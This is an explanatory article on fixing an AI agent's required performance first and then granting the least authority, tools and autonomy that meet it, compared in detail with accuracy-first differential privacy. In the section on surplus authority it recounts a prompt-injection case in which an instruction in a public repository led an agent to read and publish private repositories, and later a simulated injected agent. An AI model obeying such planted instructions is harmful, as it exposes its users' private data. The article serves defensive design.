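# Fixing required task performance first and granting AI agents the least authority that meets it

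## What does it mean to fix an agent's performance first and its authority second?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task by taking actions as well as producing text. A person states the task in ordinary language, and the agent searches, reads files, writes code or sends messages until it finishes or gets stuck. To do this, it needs access to things that matter to somebody, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a bank account. The company or person who puts the agent to work, called the deployer, therefore has to decide how much access to give it and how closely to supervise it.

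Deployers usually first decide what an agent may do, then try to get the best work out of it within those limits. To fix performance first, the deployer instead states how well the agent must do the task, then looks for the least access, freedom and model ability that will achieve it. Security engineers have asked for part of this since 1975 under the name of least privilege. Researchers in differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published statistics reveal about any one person, have worked out a version they call accuracy-first, in which they fix the accuracy and then minimise the privacy loss.

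### The parts of an agent

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that call tools in a loop on a user's behalf. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can invoke, such as a web search or a command that edits a file. Most tools connect to a service with its own access rules, which the agent satisfies with credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that identify whose authority the request carries. The planner, which breaks the task into steps and picks the next tool call, is typically the model itself, running inside a loop of ordinary code.

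These pieces often belong to different parties. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the user who asks, the planner that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be separate. That separation brings back an old security problem, the "confused deputy", in which an intermediary performs an operation using authority that the original requester may not have for it.

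*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code. It connects through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for how agents find and call tools. The user logs it in with a classic personal access token (in effect, a password for programs) that has the "repo" scope. This gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and they work in every repository the user can reach. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which takes only two read-only tools on that repository. The rest of the assistant's authority is over-privilege, meaning authority that an agent holds but its task does not need.

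Surplus authority matters because of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that an agent reads are meant to redirect what it does. Parkinson and colleagues recount a 2025 case, reported by Milanta and Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which needs write access, and the one after that might involve another repository. A token limited to the first task can't be used for the second, which is why people choose broad ones. The advice they get doesn't help much. GitHub tells users in the setup instructions for its agent server to grant only necessary permissions, but lists the broad "repo" scope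 first among the examples.

### What a deployer can hold back

A grant here means everything a deployer lets an agent use for a task. It has three parts, each of which the deployer can reduce.

A permission is an authorised operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository. An agent's authority is wider and covers everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through its tools, credentials and other agents. A deployer who counts tools can overestimate or underestimate that authority. GitHub (2026) explains that its server hides the tools that a classic token's scopes do not cover. With a newer "fine-grained" token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's programming interface enforces the permissions when a call arrives. An agent could therefore see 40 tools but be able to use only a few. The deployer could also underestimate the agent's authority, because an agent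 with separate access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can combine them to do things that nobody authorised as a whole, even if each connection looks harmless.

Autonomy is how much the agent does before a person or another check must approve. An agent that can use its write access freely has much more authority than one that needs a human to confirm each change, even though both have the same permissions.

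The remaining part is the model's ability. Capability elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools, more reasoning effort or further training. A deployer can do less of this or choose a weaker model. Listing open issues probably does not require the strongest model at its highest setting. Writers on access control generally leave out the model's ability. For example, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines a grant as a share of the user's authority that the user delegates under stated conditions, and an approval as the explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. These definitions cover permissions and autonomy but take the model as given.

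The parts can substitute for one another to some extent. A deployer who doesn't want an agent to write unsupervised can either withhold write permission or grant it and require approvals, and these options take different amounts of human time. Minimising permissions alone may only shift the burden elsewhere.

### Two optimisation problems

Let g stand for a grant. Write P(g) for performance, say the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task to an acceptable standard when it has the grant g, and A(g) for the authority that g confers. The usual, authority-first order is then:

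> maximise P(g), with g inside a fixed limit

The performance-first order is:

> minimise A(g), with P(g) ≥ p₀

The performance requirement, p₀, is the level of success that the deployer fixes in advance. A grant is sufficient if the agent reaches p₀ with it. A sufficient grant is minimal if the deployer can't remove anything from it without the agent falling below p₀.

Suppose a team wants an agent to summarize issues correctly in 95 attempts out of 100. If it fixes authority first, with the broad GitHub token as the limit, it has no reason to remove the 38 or so tools the agent doesn't need. If it fixes performance first, it chooses the two read-only tools as long as they reach 95, deliberately giving up the two extra points the full token might have provided by reaching 97.

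Mathematically the two problems are close relatives. If the authority-first limit is a cap on A(g), and somebody happens to set that cap at exactly the authority of the smallest sufficient grant, both problems end up with the same amount of authority. The case for one order over the other therefore rests on which number a deployer can sensibly name beforehand. A manager can often say what counts as a good enough summary, whereas "how much authority is appropriate?" has no obvious answer in the abstract. For some actions it is the other way round. Nobody should let an agent delete a production database because the success rate came out two points short. For these cases the performance-first problem needs a ceiling, a limit on authority that no performance requirement may override:

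> minimise A(g), with P(g) ≥ p₀ and g below the ceiling

If no grant of authority lets the agent reach the required performance, the performance-first problem has no solution, and the deployer has to decline the task or accept lower performance. The authority-first problem has a solution whenever the limit allows any grant at all, although the best performance available within that limit may be poor.

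An agent can occasionally perform better with less access, so p₀ alone does not always decide how far to cut. GitHub says it hides tools to reduce clutter and errors from impossible operations. In the same release, it merged its project-management tools because their descriptions were filling up the text that the model has to process.

Zhou and Zhang have published the closest formulation of the performance-first problem for agents. They look for a plan that meets a quality threshold q and whose required permissions all fit within the current grant. Among the plans that pass, the system should weigh how much access and disclosure each requires, its running cost and the effort it demands of the user. If no plan passes, the system can propose a specific enlargement of the grant, negotiate a reduced outcome or ask for clarification. This formulation mixes the performance-first and authority-first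 orders, since it sets both a minimum for quality and a maximum for authority.

The least authority a plan needs can be more than the least authority its task needs. Suppose an assistant has to write a report from company records. It could process the approved records locally, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service, and both reports would be accurate and complete. The outside-service plan may need every permission it includes, so an engineer who tries to trim it will find nothing to remove and wrongly conclude that the task needs all of them. A task can also have several minimal grants. One plan may need sensitive local access while another discloses data to a third party, and neither grant is smaller unless a policy ranks those harms.

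### Least privilege, and why organisations settled for roles

Least privilege is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), a retrospective, the list grew out of five principles that Saltzer had published in 1974, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user system.

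Saltzer and Schroeder gave practical reasons for the rule. It limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone misuses one. They compared it to the military's "need-to-know" rule. Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, designers should start with no access and justify each permission they add, as a performance-first deployer does.

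The phrase "necessary to complete the job" already contains a performance requirement, since the job is fixed first and the privileges follow from it. That was enough for a payroll program in 1975, which either ran or failed because it lacked access. An agent with the same permissions may complete a job one day and botch it the next, so "complete" has to be defined as a success rate or a standard before anyone can say which privileges are necessary.

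In practice, few organisations set access job by job. Administrators used to specify it for each user individually, which the *Role Based Access Control* page of NIST, the US standards institute, describes as costly and prone to error. Under role-based access control, which David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised in 1992, an administrator attaches privileges to a role such as "accountant" and then assigns people to roles. By 2010 most users in enterprises of 500 or more people worked under it. Its supporters saw roles as a way to reach least privilege. *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, a 1995 NIST bulletin, blamed excess access on cruder systems, in which finding the minimum for each job function was often too difficult or expensive. But a role covers everything its holder might do in a year, and any single task needs only part of that. Excess access is still normal. Parkinson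 and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove the reason for the compromise. Fitting a human employee's access to every new task takes people's time and coordination, but an agent's task arrives as text, so a classifier can propose the permissions in milliseconds. On a synthetic set of office tasks, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure that comes from granting every permission, and adding a per-task classifier raised this to 84.4%. In 21 of 100 test tasks, however, the classifier withheld at least one permission the agent needed, so part of the reduction comes from granting too little.

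Christodorescu and colleagues start from the same fact but find it much less reassuring. An Android app has a developer who knows its purpose and can declare its permissions, and an outsider can check that declaration against the code. With an agent there is no app or developer, only a request, such as to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in the user's session. Nobody can write this policy until the request arrives. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change when the agent's working memory already contains text from strangers. Wiping that memory would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. Readable tasks therefore make per-task grants practical, but the grants are still hard to get right.

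### Who asks for it now

Least privilege for agents is now close to official doctrine. In May 2026 Singapore convened an international meeting on AI safety research, which produced a report on agent risks with contributors from companies, universities and government institutes. The report lists least privilege first among its ten principles and goes further than the 1975 version. An agent's scope should be the minimum for its current task and should adjust as the task changes, and any increase should need explicit authorisation rather than follow from what the agent received at deployment. Singapore's media and technology regulator also recommends least privilege for agents, as does China's industry ministry, which tells deployers not to let agents run with administrator privileges.

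Microsoft published more detailed guidance in July 2026. It advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and a named human owner, and to build roles around small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams. Permissions should cover specific resources, and the agent should see only approved tools. Higher privileges should expire when the workflow ends. Parkinson and colleagues develop a similar idea, in which agents hold extra authority on a lease. Microsoft also describes how agents end up with too much access. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the first use looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, and grants broader access than it intended.

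Such guidance seldom explains how to state the performance that the grant has to support. Microsoft asks for a written purpose, covering what the agent may do and why, but gives no method for setting a success rate or testing whether a narrower role would still reach it. The Singapore text refers to the minimum necessary for the task but doesn't define "necessary". Without p₀, a deployer cannot tell whether a grant is minimal, merely smaller than before, or too small to work. When the job changed, the team with the "Reader" role had no written standard for testing a narrower grant. Zhou and Zhang include a quality threshold in their formula but take its value as given.

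## How does the accuracy-first method work in differential privacy?

If a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have diabetes, someone who already knows the diagnosis of every patient but one can work out the remaining patient's diagnosis by subtraction. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to whatever the hospital publishes, and it measures the remaining risk with a number called ε (epsilon).

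Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

> Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

One person's record can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. *Accuracy First* (Ligett, Neel and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the accuracy-first method, calls e^ε the privacy risk factor. At ε = 0.1 this factor is about 1.1, so someone who starts with even odds on a patient's diagnosis can end with odds of at most 1.1 to 1. At ε = 5 it is about 148. An ε of zero would mean perfect privacy, but *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) notes that no usefully accurate answer can have an ε of zero.

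To publish its count, the hospital can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The noise has scale Δ/ε, where the sensitivity Δ is the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1, so the published figure is off by an average of 10 patients at ε = 0.1 and one patient at ε = 1.

The accuracy-first method relies on two properties of ε. First, losses from separate releases add up, so independent answers at 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined loss of 0.3. Second, post-processing a private output, such as by rounding or averaging it, doesn't increase the loss as long as it doesn't use the original data again.

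### Fixing the accuracy first

Researchers usually choose ε and then look for the most accurate result it allows. Ligett and colleagues reversed the order because a company's product may need a certain accuracy to be worth releasing. They studied model fitting, in which an analyst picks the parameters θ that minimize the error L(θ) on the data. The analyst fixes a tolerable extra error α and looks for the smallest ε that gives L(θ) ≤ L(θ*) + α, where θ* is the best model without noise.

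One way to find that ε is to read it off a theorem. For ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, Ligett and colleagues prove that a standard private method has an expected extra error of at most

> 4√2 × (2√(p/λ) + p/λ) / (nε)

for n records with p features each. The analyst can set this equal to α and solve for ε. With the values from their experiments (77 features, 100,000 records and λ = 0.005) and α = 0.05, ε comes out at about 18. That is a risk factor of roughly 50 million, which is hardly privacy at all. The theorem has to hold for every possible dataset, including one whose coefficients are as large as the penalty allows, and real data are usually much easier to fit.

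The analyst could instead start with a small ε and raise it until the result is accurate enough. But every attempt and every accuracy check uses the private data, so the privacy losses add up. The stopping point also reveals information about the data. If the search stops at ε = 0.4, an observer learns that the results at 0.1 and 0.2 probably fell short on this dataset, though they might have been good enough on a neighbouring one.

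Ligett and colleagues' baseline is the simplest such search, which doubles ε after each failure. In the worst case, its attempts use a total of four times the ε that would have sufficed, because the last attempt can use twice the ε needed and all the attempts together use almost twice as much as the last one. Ligett and colleagues show that no other multiplier has a better worst case.

### Taking noise away in steps

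Their own algorithm also searches, but the failed attempts don't add to the privacy loss. The analyst lists privacy levels ε₁ < ε₂ < … < ε_T. The computer generates the least private version first, with Laplace noise for level ε_T, and derives the noisier versions from it one at a time. To get from level ε_{t+1} down to level ε_t, it copies the value unchanged with probability (ε_t/ε_{t+1})², and otherwise adds fresh Laplace noise of scale Δ/ε_t. Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas devised this method and showed that each version has exactly the noise distribution its level requires.

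The algorithm produces the versions by adding noise in steps, then releases them to the analyst in reverse order, starting with the noisiest. It stops at the first version that passes the accuracy check.

The earlier releases add no privacy loss because the computer made them from the later one. It made the 0.2 version from the 0.4 version using only random draws, without accessing the data again. Anybody who holds the 0.4 version could do the same and get a 0.2 version with the same statistical properties, so they would learn nothing new from the noisier release. If the noise were independent, each release would reveal more about the true value, because an observer could average several of them to cancel some of the noise.

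Take the levels 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, a sensitivity of 1, and a dataset on which 0.4 is the first level to pass. Leaving out the accuracy checks, the running totals are:

| Level | Noise scale | Accurate enough? | Total loss, independent noise | Total loss, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | No | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | Not released | – | – |

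The correlated search incurs the same privacy loss as a single release by an analyst who knew from the start that 0.4 was the right level. It also makes a finer list of levels practical. If 0.25 would have been enough, a search with more levels can stop near there instead of jumping to 0.4. Ligett and colleagues used 1,000 levels.

### Checking each result

The checks need noise too, because a model's error on private data is private information. If the analyst published a noisy error for every version, each would add to the privacy loss. AboveThreshold, an older routine, reports only whether each score has reached a threshold, and the whole sequence of checks adds a single amount, ε_A, to the privacy loss.

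The routine first adds Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε_A to the threshold, where Δ is now the most that one record can change a score. It then takes each score in turn, adds fresh noise of scale 4Δ/ε_A, and compares the result with the noisy threshold, halting at the first "yes".

A long run of "no" answers adds little privacy loss because a single shift in the threshold's noise accounts for all of them. Suppose that one record changes and every score moves by up to Δ. If the noisy threshold were also higher by Δ, every "no" would still be a "no". That shift changes the probability of the threshold's noise by a factor of at most e^(ε_A/2), however many "no" answers there are. Keeping the final "yes" may require shifting its own noise by up to 2Δ, which contributes another factor of at most e^(ε_A/2). The combined factor is at most e^(ε_A).

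With a longer list, the noise is more likely to produce a false "yes". To keep the probability of failure at γ, the analyst has to raise ε_A in proportion to log(2T/γ). With γ = 0.1, going from T = 10 levels to T = 1,000 less than doubles ε_A.

The standard analysis of AboveThreshold assumes that its questions don't depend on the private data, but in this search each question concerns a model fitted to that data. Ligett and colleagues proved that a search that stops at step t still has a privacy loss of only ε_t + ε_A, or 0.4 + ε_A in the example.

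### A loss known only after the run

On another dataset the same search might have stopped at 0.1 or gone on to 0.8. Ligett and colleagues therefore define an ex-post privacy loss, which depends on the output o that the run produced:

> Loss(o) = the maximum, over neighbours D and D′, of log( Pr[A(D) = o] / Pr[A(D′) = o] )

Once the output is known, this number limits what an observer can infer in the same way ε does. Before the run, the analyst can promise only the worst case. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* that a procedure with an ex-post guarantee also has an ordinary guarantee, set by the largest loss any output could cause. In the example, that loss is 0.8 + ε_A.

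Even this promise holds only if the algorithm returns nothing when the last level fails. In that case, the original algorithm returns θ* without noise so that it always meets the accuracy requirement, but the privacy loss is then infinite. An analyst who can't accept that has to cap ε and sometimes go without an answer, just as capping an agent's authority can leave a task undone.

### Results on regression

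Ligett and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, each cut to 100,000 records. They used ridge regression to predict the popularity of Twitter posts from 77 features, adding noise to the summary statistics from which the regression computes its coefficients. On the KDD-99 Cup data, they used logistic regression to classify network events as innocent or malicious from 38 features, adding noise to the finished coefficients. They averaged results over 80 trials per point for Twitter and 40 for KDD-99.

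On both datasets, noise reduction lost far less privacy than inverting the theorem did, even though noise reduction guarantees meeting the target with high probability and the theorem guarantees only the expected error. Doubling came closer to noise reduction but still lost more privacy. On Twitter with α = 0.05, the risk factor was about 10 for noise reduction (ε = 2.3) and about 495 for doubling (ε = 6.2). With α = 0.075, the factors were 4.65 and 56.6.

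An ε of 2.3 is still a sizeable loss, and most of it came from the checks. Their sensitivity was calculated from the largest coefficients that theory allows, but the actual coefficients were much smaller. The models were also well within the permitted error, so the search lost privacy to achieve more accuracy than required. The authors also scaled the data by its largest record, a step that is not private and that their totals leave out.

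### Gaussian noise and cheaper checks

*Brownian Noise Reduction* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Gaussian noise. Laplace noise must scale with the sum of the changes that one record can make across all coefficients, but Gaussian noise must scale only with their Euclidean length, which can be almost nine times smaller for 77 coefficients. The mechanism starts a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose variance grows with time, at the true parameters. The analyst first looks at a late point on the path, where the noise is large, and then moves back towards the start. As with Laplace noise, only the least noisy point they look at counts towards the privacy loss. The bound on that loss can fail with a small probability δ, because Gaussian noise occasionally produces outputs that reveal a lot.

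They also reduced the privacy loss from the checks. Their ReducedAboveThreshold starts with very noisy checks and removes noise from the threshold as the search goes on, so the check adds no more privacy loss than the release it approves. A search that stops at a privacy loss of 0.4 has a total loss of at most 0.8. They ran 1,000 trials on 10,000 records from each of the same two sources, and the Brownian mechanism had a lower median privacy loss than the Laplace version on both. The Laplace version also had a long tail of runs that reached the target only at a high privacy loss.

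Both kinds of noise reduction add noise to a computed answer, so they don't work with DP-SGD, the usual way to train neural networks privately, which adds noise throughout training. Ghazi and colleagues removed this restriction. Their algorithm draws a random number k once, then runs each candidate training procedure with probability e^(−ε_i k), where ε_i is the procedure's privacy level. Less private procedures have a higher ε_i, so the algorithm skips them more often. It returns the best output from the procedures it ran. If that output came from procedure i, the privacy loss is only 2ε_i plus a small constant, even if less private procedures also ran.

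In their tests on Twitter regression, this algorithm reached the target at an average ε of 0.28, compared with 0.55 for doubling and 0.77 for the Brownian mechanism. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the averages were 0.32, 0.38 and 0.62. However, the targets were easy. The accuracy target was only 60% on MNIST and, in a third test, 40% on Gisette, a two-class dataset where guessing gets about half right.

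### Whether the guarantee survives post-processing

An ordinary differential privacy guarantee still holds whatever an adversary does to the output. Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026) proved in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* that the same is true of the original ex-post definition by Ligett and colleagues, but not of the one that Whitehouse and colleagues use, which lets the privacy loss exceed its stated bound with probability δ.

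A small example shows how it fails. Suppose that the stated risk factor is 2, δ is 0.01, and a procedure has three possible outputs with these probabilities:

| Output | On dataset D | On neighbour D′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| c | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Output a breaks the bound because it can occur only on D, but its probability is within δ. Output b has a ratio of exactly 2. If somebody relabels a and b as a single output, its probability is 0.21 on D and 0.10 on D′. That ratio of 2.1 breaks the bound, so a bound-breaking output now occurs 21% of the time on D. The relabelling reveals nothing new about anyone, and the procedure still meets the usual definition of differential privacy with a δ term. But an analyst can't rely on the probability of bound-breaking outputs staying within δ after an ordinary step such as rounding or fitting a model to the output.

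Räisä and colleagues recommend a definition based on Rényi differential privacy, which limits an average of the exponentiated privacy loss instead of allowing rare exceptions. Ghazi and colleagues proposed the same definition in parallel. Räisä and colleagues proved that post-processing preserves the guarantee and that the Brownian mechanism satisfies it, with numerical bounds very close to the earlier ones.

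Their proof also gives a simpler way to describe the mechanism. The analyst first publishes a Gaussian answer with a privacy loss of 0.1 on the Rényi scale. A fresh reading adds 0.1, which raises the total to 0.2, and another adds 0.2, which raises it to 0.4. After each reading, the analyst publishes the weighted average of all the readings so far. The published answers have the same distribution as those produced by rewinding the random path.

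They also allow the accuracy check to use separate private validation data. Each person's record is in either the training set or the validation set, so the total privacy loss is the larger of the two sets' privacy losses instead of their sum. They tried this on the Adult census dataset, generating synthetic records at up to seven privacy levels until a classifier trained on them was accurate enough. Across 50 runs, the search approximately met its target. Publishing a noisy accuracy at each step led to more accurate results, while an AboveThreshold-type check led to a smaller ε.

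### Many questions about one dataset

Analysts usually ask more than one question, and ex-post privacy losses add up across questions just as other privacy losses do. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two ways to track the total loss when the analyst chooses each privacy level based on earlier answers. An odometer reports the running total, and a filter stops the analysis before the total can exceed a privacy budget.

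In *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms*, Rogers, Samorodnitsky and colleagues (2023) built filters for accuracy-first searches. A new search may start only if its largest privacy level fits within the remaining budget, but the filter later deducts only what the search used. With a budget of 1, and ignoring any budget used by the checks, a search that could have gone to 0.8 but stopped at 0.4 leaves 0.6 for the next question. The whole session then has an ordinary differential privacy guarantee, which the analyst can state in advance and which still holds after post-processing.

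Rogers and colleagues tested this by publishing counts of words used on Reddit, each meant to be within 1% of the truth, under a total ε of 1. The Brownian mechanism produced 152 counts on average and doubling produced 109, with 97% and 98% of them, respectively, within the margin. But noise reduction doesn't always produce the most counts. When Ghazi and colleagues used Laplace noise to count the users in each Reddit community, noise reduction produced 207 counts, doubling 280 and their own algorithm 328. With Gaussian noise on their largest synthetic dataset, the Brownian mechanism produced 270, doubling 174 and their algorithm 52.

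Related questions can also share answers. *ReBound* (Lahjouji, He and colleagues, 2026) stores earlier private results and reuses them when an analyst changes a threshold or combines two quantities, which adds no privacy loss if the stored results are accurate enough. In preliminary tests on New York taxi data, this cut the privacy loss of two ten-question sessions by 75% and 70%. Under fixed privacy budgets of ε = 10 and ε = 15, it answered all ten questions in both sessions, while a system without reuse answered four and three. Both budgets are far too large for strong privacy. When the remaining budget is too small to meet a question's accuracy target, the system offers a looser target that fits, which the analyst can accept or refuse.

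## Which parts of the accuracy-first method carry over to an agent's authority?

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, pose almost the same problem for language models that Ligett and colleagues posed for data analysts. They give a model a dial, g, that limits how much of its internal computation it can use. The deployer picks a setting for each request x so as to

> minimise the average of g(x), with average task score ≥ u₀

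Replacing g with ε and the task score with accuracy gives the accuracy-first problem. The two problems match closely because each higher setting of the dial includes all the computations of the lower ones, and because Rauba and colleagues expect the score to rise with the setting. With permissions, a higher setting doesn't reliably include everything the lower ones allow, and the score doesn't reliably rise with the setting.

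The comparison below is an inference from the published definitions on both sides.

| Part | Accuracy-first privacy | An agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Extra error of at most α on one dataset | Success rate of at least p₀ on tasks still to come |
| Quantity minimised | ε, a single number | The set of things the agent can cause to happen |
| Search | From the noisiest version to the least noisy, along one list | From smaller grants to larger ones, along many possible paths |
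| Stopping test | A noisy check, which adds to the privacy loss | Trial runs, which can change the world if they are live |
| Guarantee | A limit on what anyone can infer from the output | A limit on what the agent can do, if something outside the model enforces it |

The order of decisions and the direction of the search both carry over unchanged. A deployer first fixes the required task performance, then starts with a narrow grant of authority and widens it only until the agent meets that requirement. A deployer who starts with a broad grant runs the risk before learning that the agent needed less authority, just as an analyst who starts with a large ε reveals the data before learning that the result is more accurate than necessary.

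The guarantee carries over in part. ε limits what an observer can infer, however clever or well informed the observer is. A limit on authority can likewise hold whatever the agent intends. Noyan argues that nobody can misuse a credential that the deployer never issued, so the protection should last as agents become more capable and better at evasion. This is true of the credential, but the agent may reach the same resource another way, such as through a token that a tool server has kept.

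Parkinson and colleagues are more careful, stating that the limits in their design hold whatever the model does, but only under four assumptions. The most demanding is that every route by which the agent can act passes through the component that issues credentials. A prompt instruction not to use a tool is not a limit of this kind, because it works only if the model follows it. Even a well-enforced limit on authority guarantees less than ε does, because ε bounds the leak itself, while Parkinson and colleagues' bound covers only how much authority an agent holds and for how long. An agent can disclose a secret in seconds, before its authority expires.

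### A task can have several minimal grants

Any list of privacy levels has exactly one lowest level that meets the accuracy target. Comparing whole methods is harder. Räisä and colleagues point out that the final ε of an accuracy-first search varies from run to run, so an analyst can't always establish that one method is more private than another. The results of two particular runs are still easy to rank, but two grants of authority may not be.

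Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares grants by their footprints, meaning all the operations they allow. One grant is smaller than another only if its footprint fits inside the other's. Suppose an agent has to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One grant that allows this covers 286 operations in 10 services, including BigQuery's write operations. Another, which Google offers as a read-only credential, covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither footprint fits inside the other, and Google offers no smaller grant that allows the task. The task therefore has two minimal grants, and the deployer has to decide whether broad reading is worse than narrower access that includes writing.

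Xu measured how often a task has more than one minimal grant, using the tables in which Microsoft and Google list the permissions that authorise each operation. Xu grouped related operations into tasks and enumerated every minimal grant for each task. On Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's workplace services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one, depending on how the agent logs in. The figure for Google was 3.2%, which Xu attributes to its finer-grained permissions. The minimal grants for editing a message in a Teams channel allow between 6 and 265 operations, and those for managing Firebase projects allow between 248 and 12,247. Because Xu constructed the tasks from the tables, these rates may not match the work that deployed agents do.

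All of these cases arise when the task and the way of doing it are fixed, and more arise when the plan changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes an agent whose only plan at first requires reading a local credential. After the agent's state changes, its only plan is to call a remote service without reading that credential. Neither plan's set of effects contains the other's.

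Interchangeable tools have a similar effect. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents need the permissions that a project's instruction files request. It gives the example of a file that requests two editing tools that can each rename a function. The agent can lose either tool but perhaps not both, so a deployer who tests one permission at a time would find neither necessary.

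The performance-first problem can therefore produce several candidate grants instead of a single one. Zhou and Zhang suggest reporting all the adequate plans and their trade-offs when the costs can't be compared, and Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Leaving the choice to the agent is risky even if it reliably avoids surplus permissions. Xu offered six frontier models both minimal and larger grants and told them to choose the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but chose the grant with the fewest operations in only 74.1%.

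The search also gets harder. An analyst with 1,000 privacy levels has at most 1,000 versions to check, in a known order, while a deployer who can switch 40 tools on or off independently has about a trillion combinations and no single order to try them in. Simple rules may still work well. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows of two to eight Google operations, and choosing the narrowest available permission at each step gave the minimum for the whole workflow in at least 98.8% of them. Microsoft's table, where competing minimal grants are common, lacks the structure needed for the same test.

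### Extra access can make an agent worse

Less noise brings a private answer closer to the true one on average, so an analyst whose result is not accurate enough knows to reduce the noise. A similar rule holds for the plans available to an agent. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* notes that allowing more effects never removes a plan that would have completed the task. But the agent still has to choose that plan and carry it out, and extra tools can interfere with both.

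Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 questions that could be answered from memory, with and without a related but unhelpful tool. For example, they paired a question about which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather with a tool for looking up the current weather. With the tool available, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but with the weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information.

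The effect varied a great deal between models. GPT-OSS 20B lost about one percentage point and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing. All six models are at least a year old, and answering a quiz question is much simpler than most agents' work. Still, there is similar evidence from longer tasks:

- In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), four models edited documents less reliably with tools for handling files and running code than without them, with an average of 6% more degradation by the end. The agent software was basic, and the benchmark left out jobs that a short program could do, where code execution would have helped most.
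- *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that several models' success rates declined as the number of irrelevant tools grew.
- *Eta Given Delta* (2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex on software tasks, with 25 runs for each set of tools. Removing a team-chat tool and a project-planning tool made no significant difference to its accuracy, while removing the tool for reading logs lowered it noticeably.

A deployer whose agent misses the required performance p₀ therefore can't assume that a larger grant of authority will help. A grant may be insufficient even if it contains a sufficient one. This rules out some shortcuts, such as testing the middle grant in a list ordered by size and discarding all the smaller ones if it fails.

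Some of the damage comes from what the agent sees rather than what it is allowed to do. Paturi and colleagues recovered most of the lost answers by adding one sentence about the tool's scope to the models' instructions. A deployer can also hide irrelevant tools. But if the agent can still access the credentials for those tools, hiding the tools may improve performance without reducing the agent's authority.

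### Failed attempts have lasting effects

In Ligett and colleagues' search, the noisy versions that fail add nothing to the privacy loss. Something similar is true of authority if we treat grants as sets of permissions and each new grant contains the previous one. An agent that succeeds on its third grant has then never held a permission outside that grant. If the deployer instead tries two minimal grants, neither of which contains the other, the agent will have held the permissions in both, which is more than either attempt required.

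A failed attempt can have lasting effects. The agent may have sent a message, overwritten a file or placed an order, and the next attempt starts from there. It may also remember what it read. Parkinson and colleagues account for this with "sticky" properties, which stay attached to a session after the agent loses the access that introduced them. In their worked example, no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. An agent influenced by a prompt injection reads private code and then loses access to it. About 15 minutes later it asks to open a pull request (a proposed code change) on a public repository, and the system refuses because the agent may still remember the private code. The example is a simulation with numbers chosen for illustration, but the problem is general because revoking a permission doesn't erase what the agent learned by using it.

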